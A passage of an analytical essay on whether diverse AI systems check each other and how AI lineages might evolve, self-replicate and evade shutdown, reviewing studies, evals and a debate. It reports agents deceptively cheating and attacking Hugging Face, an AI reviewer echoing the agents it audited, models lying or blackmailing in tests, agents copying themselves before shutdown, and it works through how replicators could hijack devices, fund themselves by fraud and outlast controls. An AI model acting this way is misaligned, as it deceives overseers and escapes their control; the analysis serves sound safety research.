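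These agents were very similar. About 95% ran on one internal OpenAI model, and nearly all the rest ran on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. They also had the same kind of task, and many had the same reason to cheat, because their version of the task was impossible.

The incident shows that a large number of agents won't necessarily check each other, even when their developer tries to keep them apart. It is much weaker evidence about agents with different developers and opposed interests, because this group had neither. A second model took part and didn't stop the attack, but it ran only a small minority of the group and came from the same company. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and those with impossible tasks had the most reason to look for help, so the mix of models among the participants is a poor guide to how readily each model would join in.

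Wijk and colleagues used an AI agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyse the other agents' records because the records were so long. They found that it often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, its account did not make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them but couldn't rule this out. They judged that they could not have done the work in the time available without AI. An AI reviewer from another developer might have been more critical, but they didn't test one.

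### Mixed groups and uniform groups

Most studies of how groups of agents behave can't show whether diversity helps, because they run every agent on the same base model, as *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) points out. A few experiments from 2026 do compare mixed groups with uniform ones.

The best results for mixed groups concern accuracy. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), groups of four or more agents built on different models did better at formal logic than groups of the same size built on the best single model. With eight agents, the advantage reached about 14 percentage points. Logic problems have correct answers, which give agents a clear standard for recognising each other's mistakes. Agents often have no such standard for judging whether another agent is doing or planning something dangerous.

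Mixing models did less to keep a long exchange varied. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) measures how much the meaning of agents' messages still varies late in a run:

| Group | Late diversity |
|---|---|
| All Phi-4 | 0.405 |
| All GPT-4-mini | 0.346 |
| Mixed | 0.249 |
| All DeepSeek-V3 | 0.219 |

The mixed groups wrote less varied text than two of the three uniform ones. They wrote more varied text than the third, but that difference could be due to chance. There were only three mixed runs, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, the result is awkward for Zenil's group, which treats variety in what agents write as a sign of resilience, because having different models talk to each other didn't preserve that variety.

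*Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tests something closer to oversight. In one test, one model writes computer code and a second reviews it, in all six pairings of three models. In another, evaluators built on different models assess job applicants while one agent in the group works against the rest. A third simulates the peer review of research papers. In all three tests, models from different families shared blind spots, so a reviewer from a different family could still miss what the first model had missed. This fits the correlated errors that other researchers have found in models working separately.

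A fair test of mutual checking would put a harmful agent into a group and vary only the diversity of its honest members. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026) takes this approach. It starts with a panel that already contains a malicious agent, replaces one honest member with an honest agent from a different model family, and examines whether the remaining honest agents do better or worse. The panels answer maths and science questions, so a malicious agent can at most spread a wrong answer. Researchers could use the same design in simulations where agents control money or computer systems, and the honest members would have to stop the damage and repair it.

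## What selection favours when AI systems are copied

A group of honest agents may restrain a harmful one today but fail to do so later, because copying changes the make-up of the group. If harmful agents leave more copies than honest ones, they become more common, even if they never corrupt an honest agent. How quickly this happens depends on the size of their advantage and how often new copies appear.

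### How a small advantage spreads

Suppose one AI agent in a million has some new trait, and agents with the trait leave 5% more copies per generation than the others. The ratio of agents with the trait to agents without it then grows by 5% each generation. If p is the share with the trait, p₀ is its starting value, s is the advantage and t is the number of generations,

p/(1 − p) = (1 + s)^t × p₀/(1 − p₀)

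The trait reaches half the population when the left side equals 1, which takes ln(999,999)/ln(1.05), or about 283 generations.

| Share with the trait | Generations at a 5% advantage | Generations at a 50% advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 142 | 17 |
| 1% | 189 | 23 |
| 50% | 283 | 34 |
| 99% | 377 | 45 |

The trait stays rare for most of this time. At generation 142, a random sample of a thousand agents would include, on average, only one with the trait. The calculation is the same whether the agents gain their 5% by giving better answers or by talking customers out of cancelling.

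If a new generation of models appears every six months, 283 generations take more than 140 years, and the conditions that favoured the trait will probably change before then. If agents instead copy and revise their prompts every hour, the same number takes about 12 days.

A rare trait can die out by chance even if it is advantageous. In standard models, a single copy with a 5% advantage has only about a one in ten chance of founding a lasting lineage. Developers can also find and delete agents that have the trait. If they delete one in 20 of them each generation, a 5% advantage becomes a slight disadvantage (1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975). To stop a trait with a 50% advantage, they have to delete more than a third each generation.

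Developers can also correct the copies. An equation that George Price published in 1970 separates this effect from selection:

w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Here z is an agent's score on some trait, w is the number of copies it leaves, and Δz is its copies' average score minus its own. Bars mark averages. Suppose half the agents break a rule in 10% of their jobs and leave 0.9 copies each, while the other half break it in 20% and leave 1.1. Selection, the first term, raises the average rate of rule-breaking from 15% to 15.5%. But if developers retrain every copy so that its rate is one percentage point below its parent's, the second term is −1 and the average falls to 14.5%. Much of the dispute about AI evolution is about which term will be larger.

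### Hendrycks's argument

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour.

For the first claim, he uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection: variation, retention and differences in fitness. Retention doesn't require copying, because even a model trained from scratch will resemble its predecessors if developers reuse the architecture, data and training environments.

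The second claim depends on competition. Hendrycks imagines companies that give their agents broad goals and side-constraints, such as "don't break the law". A less scrupulous company tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. That agent may seldom break the law, but it has all of a law-abiding agent's options and more, so it tends to do better and spread. Companies also drop human checks that have found nothing wrong for months, because checking is expensive and companies that keep doing it lose business to those that stop.

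The extra options open to an agent with weak constraints help it compete only if they are profitable. Suppose breaking a rule gains a company 100 and the authorities catch one offender in ten. With a fine of 500, the expected penalty is 50, so breaking the rule is still profitable. Raising the fine to 2,000 makes the expected penalty 200, and the law-abiding agent does better. Competition therefore favours weak constraints only where enforcement is weak, though agents that learn to hide what they do would weaken enforcement further.

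Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps a system spread, often at others' expense, even if the system has no bad intentions. One of his examples is lions, which often kill cubs fathered by other males so that the mother will mate again. But he also says that an AI is often behaving selfishly when it automates a task and leaves someone jobless. This definition would also cover tractors, which replaced farm workers. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, gives the further example of an AI that helps people build more intelligent AIs that happen to be harder to interpret. Such a broad definition makes it easy to show that selection favours selfish AI, but it also means that selfish AI need not deceive anyone or resist shutdown.

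Hendrycks agrees with supporters of an AI ecosystem that variety makes a population resilient, and he too gives the example of farmers who plant several kinds of seed. But he means that the AI population would be resilient, not that people would be safer. In his optimistic story, which he thinks highly improbable, one trustworthy company's algorithm dominates the market. He expects humans to add useful variety to groups of AIs at first, but not once AIs are better at everything.

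He also cites the geneticist Ronald Fisher's theorem that populations adapt at a rate proportional to their variation. In the example with Price's equation, half the agents leave 0.9 copies and half leave 1.1, so the variance is 0.01. If their offspring inherit these rates, the average rises from 1 to 1.01 in the next generation. With 0.8 and 1.2 copies, the variance is 0.04 and the average rises to 1.04, so doubling the differences makes adaptation four times as fast. Diversity can therefore speed up the evolution of harmful traits as well as useful ones, but only if the differences affect copying. Ten monitors that use different methods don't speed up selection if people run the same number of copies of each.

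### From breeding to an open ecosystem

In *Evolvable AI*, published in Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS) in April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry give human control more weight than Hendrycks does. According to The Brighter Side of News, they consider the breeder scenario less likely to end in catastrophe than the ecosystem scenario. They also name two thresholds that AI has yet to cross: people still provide all its maintenance, and developers' deployment policies still limit open-ended evolution. The policy limit is fragile because a company can change its policy whenever it likes.

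Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* quotes long passages on how breeding could become less controlled. According to these passages, openly released models are cheap to copy and modify, so users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. Selection also acts on a model at several stages. A company may train it to be docile, but platforms may then favour versions that hold users' attention, and criminals may favour versions that slip past filters. These later stages can bring back traits that the company's training removed.

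A system can do enormous damage just by spreading well. The paper's example is cyanobacteria, whose photosynthesis oxygenated the atmosphere and made much of the planet hostile to earlier organisms.

A system also doesn't have to be clever to manipulate a host, as the rabies virus shows. Hendrycks gives another example, the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that has to get from an ant into a grazing animal. It makes the ant climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a cow is likely to eat it. Flukes don't need to understand ants for this to evolve, because those that happened to alter an ant's behaviour in this way left more offspring. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think people have similar weaknesses, including a taste for sugar and a desire for affection and attention, which they say language models can already exploit. *Robot Evolution* argues that robots with the intelligence of animals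 could do serious harm, especially if they cooperated in large numbers as ants and wasps do.

But these parasites evolved over a very long time and failed in a great many hosts. An AI lineage would also need to try changes on many people. Popular chatbots already have hundreds of millions of users, though so far their developers decide which changes to keep.

The authors also suggest that evolvable AI could become a major transition in evolution, comparable to the origin of complex cells. The commentary in Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) is sceptical. AI is becoming more complex, and teams of agents are making it less clear what counts as a single AI, but ordinary evolution produces similar changes on a smaller scale. A partnership in which humans and machines evolved together would be better evidence of a major transition.

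### How controls can select for evasion

Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics because the drug kills the susceptible ones, while the resistant ones survive and reproduce. Müller and his co-authors expect AI systems that copy themselves to evolve in the same way. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's summary of the argument, any attempt to control reproduction will select most strongly for traits that allow escape, unless the control is perfect.

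Suppose each member of a lineage makes 1.05 copies per generation on average, and a monitor deletes 10% of them. Each member then leaves 0.945 surviving copies, and the lineage shrinks. If the monitor deletes only 2% of a variant's copies, each member of that variant leaves 1.029, and the variant grows. A stricter monitor that deletes half of the ordinary copies increases the variant's relative advantage.

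But the stricter monitor also leaves less time for the variant to appear. A lineage that starts with 1,000 members makes about 19,000 more copies before it dies out under the laxer monitor, and about 2,200 under the stricter one. If one copy in 10,000 can evade monitoring, we should expect about two such copies under the laxer monitor and 0.2 under the stricter one. Control therefore doesn't have to be perfect, but it has to work quickly and everywhere. Health workers eradicated smallpox with a vaccine that didn't protect everyone, though no one has eradicated any other human disease.

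*Evolving AI* (2026), a blog post on the paper, points out that AI systems could look for ways around a control and create the variation they need, rather than depend on lucky copying errors. The post also questions whether it is enough to keep evolving systems in a sandbox (an environment isolated from other computers) until people have tested them, because a system might trick its testers into thinking it is safe.

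### The case for domestication

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He uses Lewontin's minimal conditions to show that AI undergoes natural selection, but the selfishness he predicts is typical of blind selection, in which no one chooses what reproduces. Dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions, because dogs vary, they inherit temperament, and some leave more puppies than others. But breeders usually kill dogs that attack people, or stop them from reproducing, so many breeds are gentle and obedient.

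For Boudry and Friederich, a population is domesticated if people control its reproduction, and it goes feral if it escapes that control. They use a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian in several respects:

| | Typical Darwinian evolution | Today's AI |
|---|---|---|
| New variants | Mostly small, unplanned changes | Often large changes that engineers plan |
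| Inheritance | From parents | Also from rivals and older systems |
| Choice of winners | Blind | By people with aims |
| Control of reproduction | By the organisms | By people |

Boudry and Friederich think how winners are chosen matters most. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself. Their argument about inheritance is less reassuring. They say natural selection weakens when innovations pass freely between lineages, but bacteria exchange genes freely, and this helps antibiotic resistance spread.

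They claim only that any dangerous traits in domesticated AI would reflect what its breeders wanted, not that domesticated AI is safe. An army could breed AI weapons for lethality, just as people have bred vicious dogs.

This is hardest to maintain if an AI can work out how people select it, because a selfish system could then hide its selfishness until after its release. Boudry and Friederich reply that the argument is circular, because a system must already be selfish to have a reason to hide it. This is a good reply to the claim that deception explains where selfishness comes from. But selection can reward concealment without any prior motive, as it did when programs in the digital soup of Cicala's group evolved to behave differently during tests. Boudry and Friederich add that deception would have to build up over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it.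 That is an obstacle, but its size depends on how good the designers' tests are.

They also doubt that a superintelligent AI would leave its own evolution to blind selection, since it could design its successors. This is a reason to doubt that AIs would undergo Darwinian evolution, but it doesn't show that they would be safe. They admit that if a deceptive AI caused an existential catastrophe in some other way, it would matter little that natural selection was not the cause.

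### The exchange in PNAS

Boudry published a long reply to *Evolvable AI* online and condensed it into a letter, "Domesticated, not feral", which appeared in PNAS in July 2026. He disagrees with *Evolvable AI* about how close today's AI is to the ecosystem scenario.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine are gradually getting closer to it. Boudry correctly replies that people wrote the coding benchmarks that determine which of the machine's agents reproduce, and that none of them does so in the wild.

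The paper also describes choice by many users and companies as more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry replies that domestication has usually worked this way. Thousands of people bred dogs and crops for their own purposes, without any central plan and with varied results. He thinks a similar variety of breeders makes it less likely that AI will converge on one selfish type. This is perhaps the best evolutionary argument for diversity in the dispute, because it concerns diversity among the people doing the selecting. But a variety of breeders protects only against traits on which they disagree. A law firm, a games company and an army want different things from AI, yet all three will keep a system that appears to work well. Hendrycks lists appearing useful as a trait that many separate AI lineages might evolve.

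Boudry also rejects the objection that selecting for cognitive ability, unlike breeding cows for milk, makes a population harder to control. He points to chess computers, which have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming harder to control. They are a weak test because a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent that can write code, spend money and read about its own testing has many more ways to get out of control.

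Boudry accepts the comparison with antibiotics and thinks it plausible that some AI will eventually go feral, through an accident or a malicious release. But he expects an arms race that neither side wins for good, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. He adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. However, a fungus that people helped to spread around the world has probably wiped out about 90 species of amphibian, and it could do so partly because it also lives on species that tolerate it. Parasites that need one particular host tend to die out with it, so the ones we see today are mostly those that didn't destroy their hosts. Boudry recognises that humans wiped out several large animals, but notes that feral AIs would face competition from domesticated ones. His reassurance therefore depends partly on the other AIs in the ecosystem staying domesticated.

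Müller and colleagues replied on 2 July. They argue that even breeding can go wrong, because people can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour, and tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. Suppose a system fails disastrously once in a million uses. Ten thousand tests have about a 1% chance of revealing the failure, but if people use the system ten million times a day, it will fail this way about ten times a day.

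Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders have nearly always judged by outward traits, without understanding the genes behind them. This shows that breeding can work without such understanding. But breeders also missed problems, such as the high levels of a natural toxin in Lenape, a new potato that American growers planted in the late 1960s and that left the market within a few years. A breeder can recall a potato before most people have eaten it, but a software company can deliver a faulty model to all its customers on the same day.

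The reply also says that a trade-off between usefulness and controllability makes the risk worse. This is plausible because an agent that works without human approval finishes more jobs but gives people fewer chances to stop it. The trade-off isn't universal, since a model that reliably follows instructions is both more useful and easier to control. Boudry cites the argument that competition pushes AI companies towards better alignment. Both effects are probably real, and researchers could measure which is larger for a given product.

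Part of the disagreement about deception is over what the word means. Müller and his co-authors say that AI systems already deceive people. Boudry argues that biological deception serves the deceiver's own survival or reproduction, and that a deployed language model has no such stake. When a model lies or blackmails in a test, he thinks it is continuing the kind of story its prompt suggests. The distinction doesn't help the person who is lied to, and Boudry concedes that the appearance of deception is worrying enough. But if he is right, a model's lies should vary with the prompt, rather than consistently helping the system to spread, as lies built up by selection would.

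The dispute over timing is harder to settle because neither side gives a probability or a date that events could prove wrong. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry consider the threat urgent, while Boudry thinks current techniques have not brought us to the verge of it. In April, according to The Brighter Side of News, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry wrote that known agents could not fully replicate themselves. By July, they were citing tests in which AI systems copied themselves, though they still called this only a step towards the ecosystem scenario.

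This makes the burden of proof important. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They add that the only acceptable course is to plan for the worst outcome experts consider possible, since those outcomes include the collapse of society. Boudry replies that precaution can also do harm, as when Denmark and other countries suspended the AstraZeneca COVID vaccine over fears of blood clots, although COVID itself caused far more clots. He still takes seriously a narrower principle that applies only to catastrophic and irreversible risks.

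Boudry's general argument is stronger, because planning only for the worst outcome ignores its probability and the downsides of preventing it. But cost-effectiveness is already part of the precautionary principle his opponents quote, and some measures have small downsides compared with the harm they might prevent. Both sides support a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents into the wild. Their disagreement matters more for restrictions that would also stop useful activities, such as ordinary users modifying open models.

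### What the market selects

Market competition often rewards safety. Boudry and Friederich give the example of aviation, where airlines compete for passengers who want safe flights and regulators investigate accidents. Pan Am went bankrupt partly because the 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed its security failures, damaged its reputation and cost it money. Nuclear power also became safer, despite predictions that competition would erode its standards.

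These industries became safer because accidents were visible and someone was held responsible for them. AI products can harm people in less obvious ways, and the buyer may even enjoy the experience. Rana and Singh list user engagement among the pressures that could select AI variants, but engagement is a poor measure of whether a conversation helped the user.

OpenAI saw this in April 2025, when an update to its GPT-4o model unintentionally made the model flatter users excessively. The company said it had begun to use people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional training signal, and that this had weakened the signal holding flattery in check. These ratings favoured flattery. In trials, users seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and withdrew it within days.

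Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder works towards a chosen result, from unconscious selection, in which people keep the animals they like best and change the breed without meaning to. Market choice among AI products is mostly unconscious selection. People decide what to buy, train and run, as in breeding, but the overall result may be something that none of them chose, as in natural selection.

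Boudry puts AI that companies optimise for engagement in the same category as cigarettes designed to be addictive, because in both cases the harm comes from people seeking profit. Müller and his co-authors ask who was really in control when people bred sugar beet for more sugar or cannabis for more THC, its main intoxicant. The two descriptions lead to nearly the same predictions about the product, but Boudry's is more useful for deciding what to do because it identifies a company that a court can fine. A court would have nobody to fine if an AI lineage copied itself and had no owner.

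Users' affection can also affect how long a model survives. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested that they missed the old model, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. GPT-4o's future depended on how attached users had become to it, and flattery encourages attachment. This complicates Boudry's claim that nothing about a deployed model's future propagation depends on how well it deceives anyone. Users' influence was limited, though, because OpenAI controlled the copying, and it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. If it had released the weights openly, users could have kept the model running.

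## How close AI systems are to spreading on their own

OpenAI could retire GPT-4o because it controlled every copy. To spread without human help, an AI system would need to make a working copy of itself, obtain a computer to run the copy, pay for that computer or keep using it some other way, and avoid shutdown long enough to repeat the process. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues called a similar set of abilities "autonomous replication and adaptation" in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023). The agents they tested could complete only the easiest tasks on their list. Agents have improved a lot since then, but most of the news about self-replicating AI concerns copying, which is probably the easiest of these four steps.

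### Making a copy

A language model is a file of weights plus the software that runs it, so any computer with enough storage can hold a copy. Researchers therefore test whether an agent can work out how to make a working copy of itself. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), a group at Fudan University in Shanghai tested agents built on two open models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba. The agent using Meta's model succeeded in five of ten trials and the one using Alibaba's in nine of ten, according to Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself*.

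The researchers had told the agents to replicate and given them the tools, and nobody tried to stop them. Critics pointed out that the whole task took about 30 steps, most of them routine for a language model. The agents often worked around missing files and software conflicts without help, which did show some resourcefulness.

In March 2025, the same group reported that 11 of 32 AI systems could copy themselves, including some small enough to run on a personal computer. Müller and colleagues cite this work as evidence of self-replication "without explicit prompting". In the relevant part of the experiment, the researchers didn't tell the agent to copy itself, but they had left a file with a notice that the old version would be permanently shut down. The agent may have treated the notice as a hint, so this is weak evidence that AI systems copy themselves unprompted. Müller and colleagues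 also cite a May 2026 test in which language models broke into other computers and copied themselves there. According to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, the researchers had told the models to replicate and had chosen deliberately vulnerable systems.

An agent can also spread without copying any model weights. One built with OpenClaw, an open-source framework, consists mainly of about 50 kilobytes of text, which can be copied in an instant, and it sends its requests to a model on someone else's server. The company that runs the model can therefore stop all the copies by closing their accounts. A lineage that carries its own weights can't be stopped this way, but it has to move files that are at least tens of thousands of times larger.

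### Obtaining computers

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the separate skills that replication requires. Its benchmark, *RepliBench*, has 86 tasks in 20 families, which cover acquiring resources, obtaining a model's weights, running a copy on a new computer and keeping it running. When the institute introduced the benchmark in 2025, it judged that none of the five leading models it tested posed a credible threat, though they succeeded at many of the tasks.

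The best of the five, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families when it had ten attempts at each task. This is a generous standard, because an agent that succeeds in one attempt in 15 has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Outside a laboratory, failed attempts might also alert someone.

Models did consistently well at obtaining computing power, for example by navigating a cloud provider's website. They did worse at getting copies of themselves to run on it and at keeping their access. In December 2025, the institute reported that success on its self-replication tests in controlled settings had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years.

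That is fast progress, but to spread, an agent has to complete all the steps in sequence. If replication took five steps and an agent had a 60% chance of completing each one, it would succeed only about 8% of the time. At 90% per step, it would succeed 59% of the time. A modest further improvement in the separate skills could therefore greatly increase the overall success rate. AISI does not claim that an agent able to do every component task could necessarily replicate.

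Renting computers usually requires money and often proof of identity. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, considered another possibility, which is that small models could spread through poorly secured household devices such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes. They work for Anthropic, which published their results on 12 October 2026. The table gives the main ones, with details from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*:

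| Model | Billions of weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 | Set up a running model on 8 of 9 types of hardware |
| Gemma 4 26B | 26 | Ran slowly across 15 television boxes linked together |
| GLM-5.2 | 744 | Installed a model on all 8 simulated devices in 4 of 5 trials |

GLM-5.2 was the only open model to complete the whole sequence without help from a larger model. It did not copy itself, but ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each simulated device. The devices let in anyone who connected. GLM-5.2 is far too large for household hardware, and the models that came closest to fitting could not reliably manage the process. The 15 boxes together produced 0.39 tokens a second, so a page of 500 tokens took more than 20 minutes.

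Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 in these tests by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, and think small self-replicating models may be possible soon afterwards. This forecast is based on a simplified test. Anthropic stressed that it had not shown an AI system spreading by itself across real household devices, according to Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns*.

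Outside experts disagreed about how worrying this is. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the work an interesting paper "with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration", according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Anthropic competes with the makers of open models, so it has a commercial interest in the risks those models pose. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was troubled by the prospect of a worm that can improvise. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought the scenario was reasonable to consider but warned against reading it as a prediction.

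### Paying for computers, or stealing the use of them

There is much less evidence on whether an AI system could support itself. In spring 2025, Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its office for about a month, and the shop lost money. Later models did better, but the shop's owner supplied the computing power, so these results are weak evidence on whether an AI system could earn enough to pay for its own.

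Small differences in income could greatly change how fast AI systems spread. Suppose a copy pays $48 a day to rent a processor and earns $51, and starting another copy takes $50. It saves $3 a day, enough for 0.06 new copies a day. If its earnings fall 4%, to $49, it saves $1 a day and makes 0.02 new copies, a third as many.

Fraud is one way a self-replicating model might get income. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* quotes Anthropic as saying that such a model might scam people for computing credits. A copy on a hijacked device doesn't need an income, because the device's owner pays for the electricity.

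Hijacked household devices provide little computing power. Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices), included more than 1.8 million Android devices. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* reports Anthropic's estimate that a fleet of similar size could run about 133,000 copies of a model, with the combined power of at most about 40 Nvidia H100 processors, the number in five ordinary AI servers. That is far less powerful than the AI botnet that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned a month earlier could hijack "the entire internet". To become that powerful, a lineage of AI systems would need to get into data centres, where security is much better.

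### Avoiding shutdown

There is also little evidence that AI systems can avoid being shut down. In one of the Fudan group's scenarios, agents copied themselves before someone could shut them down, but the researchers had programmed them to do this. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 relied on models that OpenAI was running, so the company could cut them off.

Large models are hard to hide. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, offensive cybersecurity specialist Jamieson O'Reilly points out that sending 100 gigabytes across a company's network for every new machine would be very noticeable. A smaller model attracts less attention, and few people monitor what their television box sends. Zhou and Freeman add that a lineage spread over many such devices would have no central point to switch off.

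Defenders can still reduce the population without a central point to attack, if they remove copies faster than new ones appear. Restarting an infected device was enough to remove Mirai, a worm that hijacked hundreds of thousands of cameras and routers in 2016. But if the owner kept the factory password, another copy often arrived within minutes. Whether a lineage survives therefore depends on how fast it makes copies and how fast it loses them.

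### When copies spread

If people shut copies down at a rate of 0.05 a day, the copy that makes 0.06 new copies a day lasts 20 days on average and leaves 20 × 0.06 = 1.2 successors. The population grows by 0.06 − 0.05 = 0.01, or 1%, a day, so it doubles in about 69 days. If each copy makes only 0.02 new copies a day, it leaves 0.4 successors and the population dies out.

Even in the growing case, most escapes fail. Let q be the probability that a single founder's line eventually dies out. The first thing to happen to the founder is a shutdown with probability 0.05/0.11 or a copying with probability 0.06/0.11. After a copying there are two systems, and the line dies out only if both of their lines do, which has probability q². Therefore

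q = 0.05/0.11 + (0.06/0.11)q²

The solutions are 1 and 0.05/0.06, or about 83%. The smaller one is the probability that a single founder's line dies out when each copy leaves more than one successor on average. With 20 independent founders, the probability that all the lines die out is (0.05/0.06)²⁰, or about 3%.

| | 0.06 new copies a day | 0.02 new copies a day |
|---|---|---|
| Successors per copy | 1.2 | 0.4 |
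| Population | Doubles in 69 days | Halves in 23 days |
| One founder's line persists | 17% | 0% |
| At least one of 20 founders' lines persists | 97% | 0% |

Early failures are therefore not very reassuring. A population started by five founders of the growing type will die out about 40% of the time, and an observer might wrongly conclude that the type cannot spread.

Real rates of spread would not stay constant, because defenders would probably react once they noticed the copies, and a lineage would run out of usable devices. Centrum.cz reports that Qwen took 28 to 51 hours to set up a model, and the larger Gemma model took 71 to 150. These times fit Zhou and Freeman's expectation that a population on household devices would take days to double.

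### Why many lineages are harder to stop

An ecosystem with many AI lineages has more chances for one of them to spread. The danger also depends on the best replicator, not the average one. Suppose each copy makes 0.02 new copies a day in 19 lineages and 0.06 in a twentieth. The average is 0.022, far below the 0.05 needed to replace the copies that people shut down, but a single founder from the twentieth lineage still has a 17% chance of starting a population that lasts.

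Variety also helps lineages survive a countermeasure. If 20 founders all spread through the same security flaw, and defenders have a 50% chance of finding a fix that stops them all, at least one lineage persists about 49% of the time. If each founder instead uses a different flaw, and defenders have an independent 50% chance of fixing each one, that rises to about 82%. Diverse monitors are hard to fool for the same reason, but here diversity helps the replicators, because defenders have to stop every lineage.

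Anthropic made a similar point about its own tests, saying that a "swarm of different models" on different hardware, using different ways to replicate, might be a more realistic worst case than a worm based on one model (quoted in The Indian Express, *AI could 'self-replicate' and hijack internet, warns Anthropic*).

Competition between rival lineages would not necessarily help device owners, though Ridley might reply that rivals would keep each other in check. Suppose 5% of copies are removed each day, cleaned devices can be infected again, and copying gets harder as free devices run out. A lineage whose copies each make 0.06 new copies a day when every device is free stops growing once it holds 17% of devices, because 0.83 × 0.06 is about 0.05. A rival whose copies each make 0.10 keeps growing until it holds half. By then each copy of the weaker lineage makes only 0.03 new copies a day,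 which is below the removal rate, so that lineage dies out. The owners have now lost half their devices instead of 17%. Mirai also removed competing malware from the devices it infected, and this did not help their owners.

### Copying without evolving

A lineage can spread widely without adapting. In January 2003, the Slammer worm, a 376-byte program, infected about 75,000 computers, most of them within ten minutes. At first, the number of infected computers doubled about every 8.5 seconds. But the copies were identical, so none had an advantage that selection could favour, and the same security update stopped them all.

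LaBar and colleagues mention computer viruses as an apparent counterexample to the idea that anything that replicates can evolve. Unlike the programs in Tierra and Avida, a virus normally copies itself exactly, and a rare copying error is much more likely to break it than improve it. Some viruses disguise themselves by changing how their code looks with each copy, but the code still does the same things.

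Worms change over the years because people change them. After Mirai's author published its code in 2016, other criminals produced many variants. *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) cites the security researcher Michael Bailey, who points out that infecting each new type of device required human work. This resembles the breeder scenario, with criminals as the breeders. Variety among devices has therefore given people some protection, because a worm written for one kind of camera usually can't infect another.

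AI could weaken that protection. The theoretical biologist alexwasburne argues that software has long been able to replicate, but that AI models can do more than older viruses, such as write a different message for each victim and read the code on an unfamiliar device. Qwen's success on eight of nine types of hardware supports this, though setting up a model on a machine is easier than breaking into the machine.

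An AI lineage would probably adapt by changing its notes and instructions before its weights. Copying errors are unlikely to produce useful changes to the weights, because software can easily detect them and a random change to a few of several billion weights usually makes little difference. Fine-tuning produces more useful changes, but it takes much more memory than running a model, and a cheap television box barely has enough to run its share of a model split across several devices. Notes are small and easy to edit. They can't improve the underlying model, but the agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine improved a great deal without any change to theirs.

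Anthropic has observed a heritable change of this kind in the laboratory. When Qwen passed notes from one generation to the next, its success rate at setting up hardware rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%, according to Centrum.cz. Later generations did better because they could learn from earlier failures. They inherited what earlier agents had learned, but this falls short of natural selection because it doesn't require copies with better notes to displace the others.

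Such learning could still turn a shrinking population into a growing one. Suppose a lineage loses 0.05 copies a day and makes 0.03 new ones, with 45% of its attempts succeeding. If better notes raise the success rate to 84% and nothing else changes, it makes 0.056 new copies a day, slightly more than it loses. Once lineages with different notes compete for devices, selection could add to the gains from learning.

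No AI system is publicly known to have spread on its own outside a laboratory. O'Reilly said in May 2026 that he knew of no malware in the wild that spread by copying a language model from machine to machine. In October, Anthropic said that no fully autonomous "rogue replicator" existed, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices*. Earlier that year, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into real organisations' systems during badly configured tests, but said that Claude had not copied itself out in any of them, Common Dreams reported. Müller and colleagues say that the self-copying seen so far is "not yet a consequence of evolution".

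Security researchers would probably notice a large population of AI replicators, as they noticed Kimwolf. They could easily miss a few dozen copies on neglected devices. A lineage that doubles every 69 days would take almost two years to grow from one copy to a thousand.

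## Controls on copying, and what they cost the proposal

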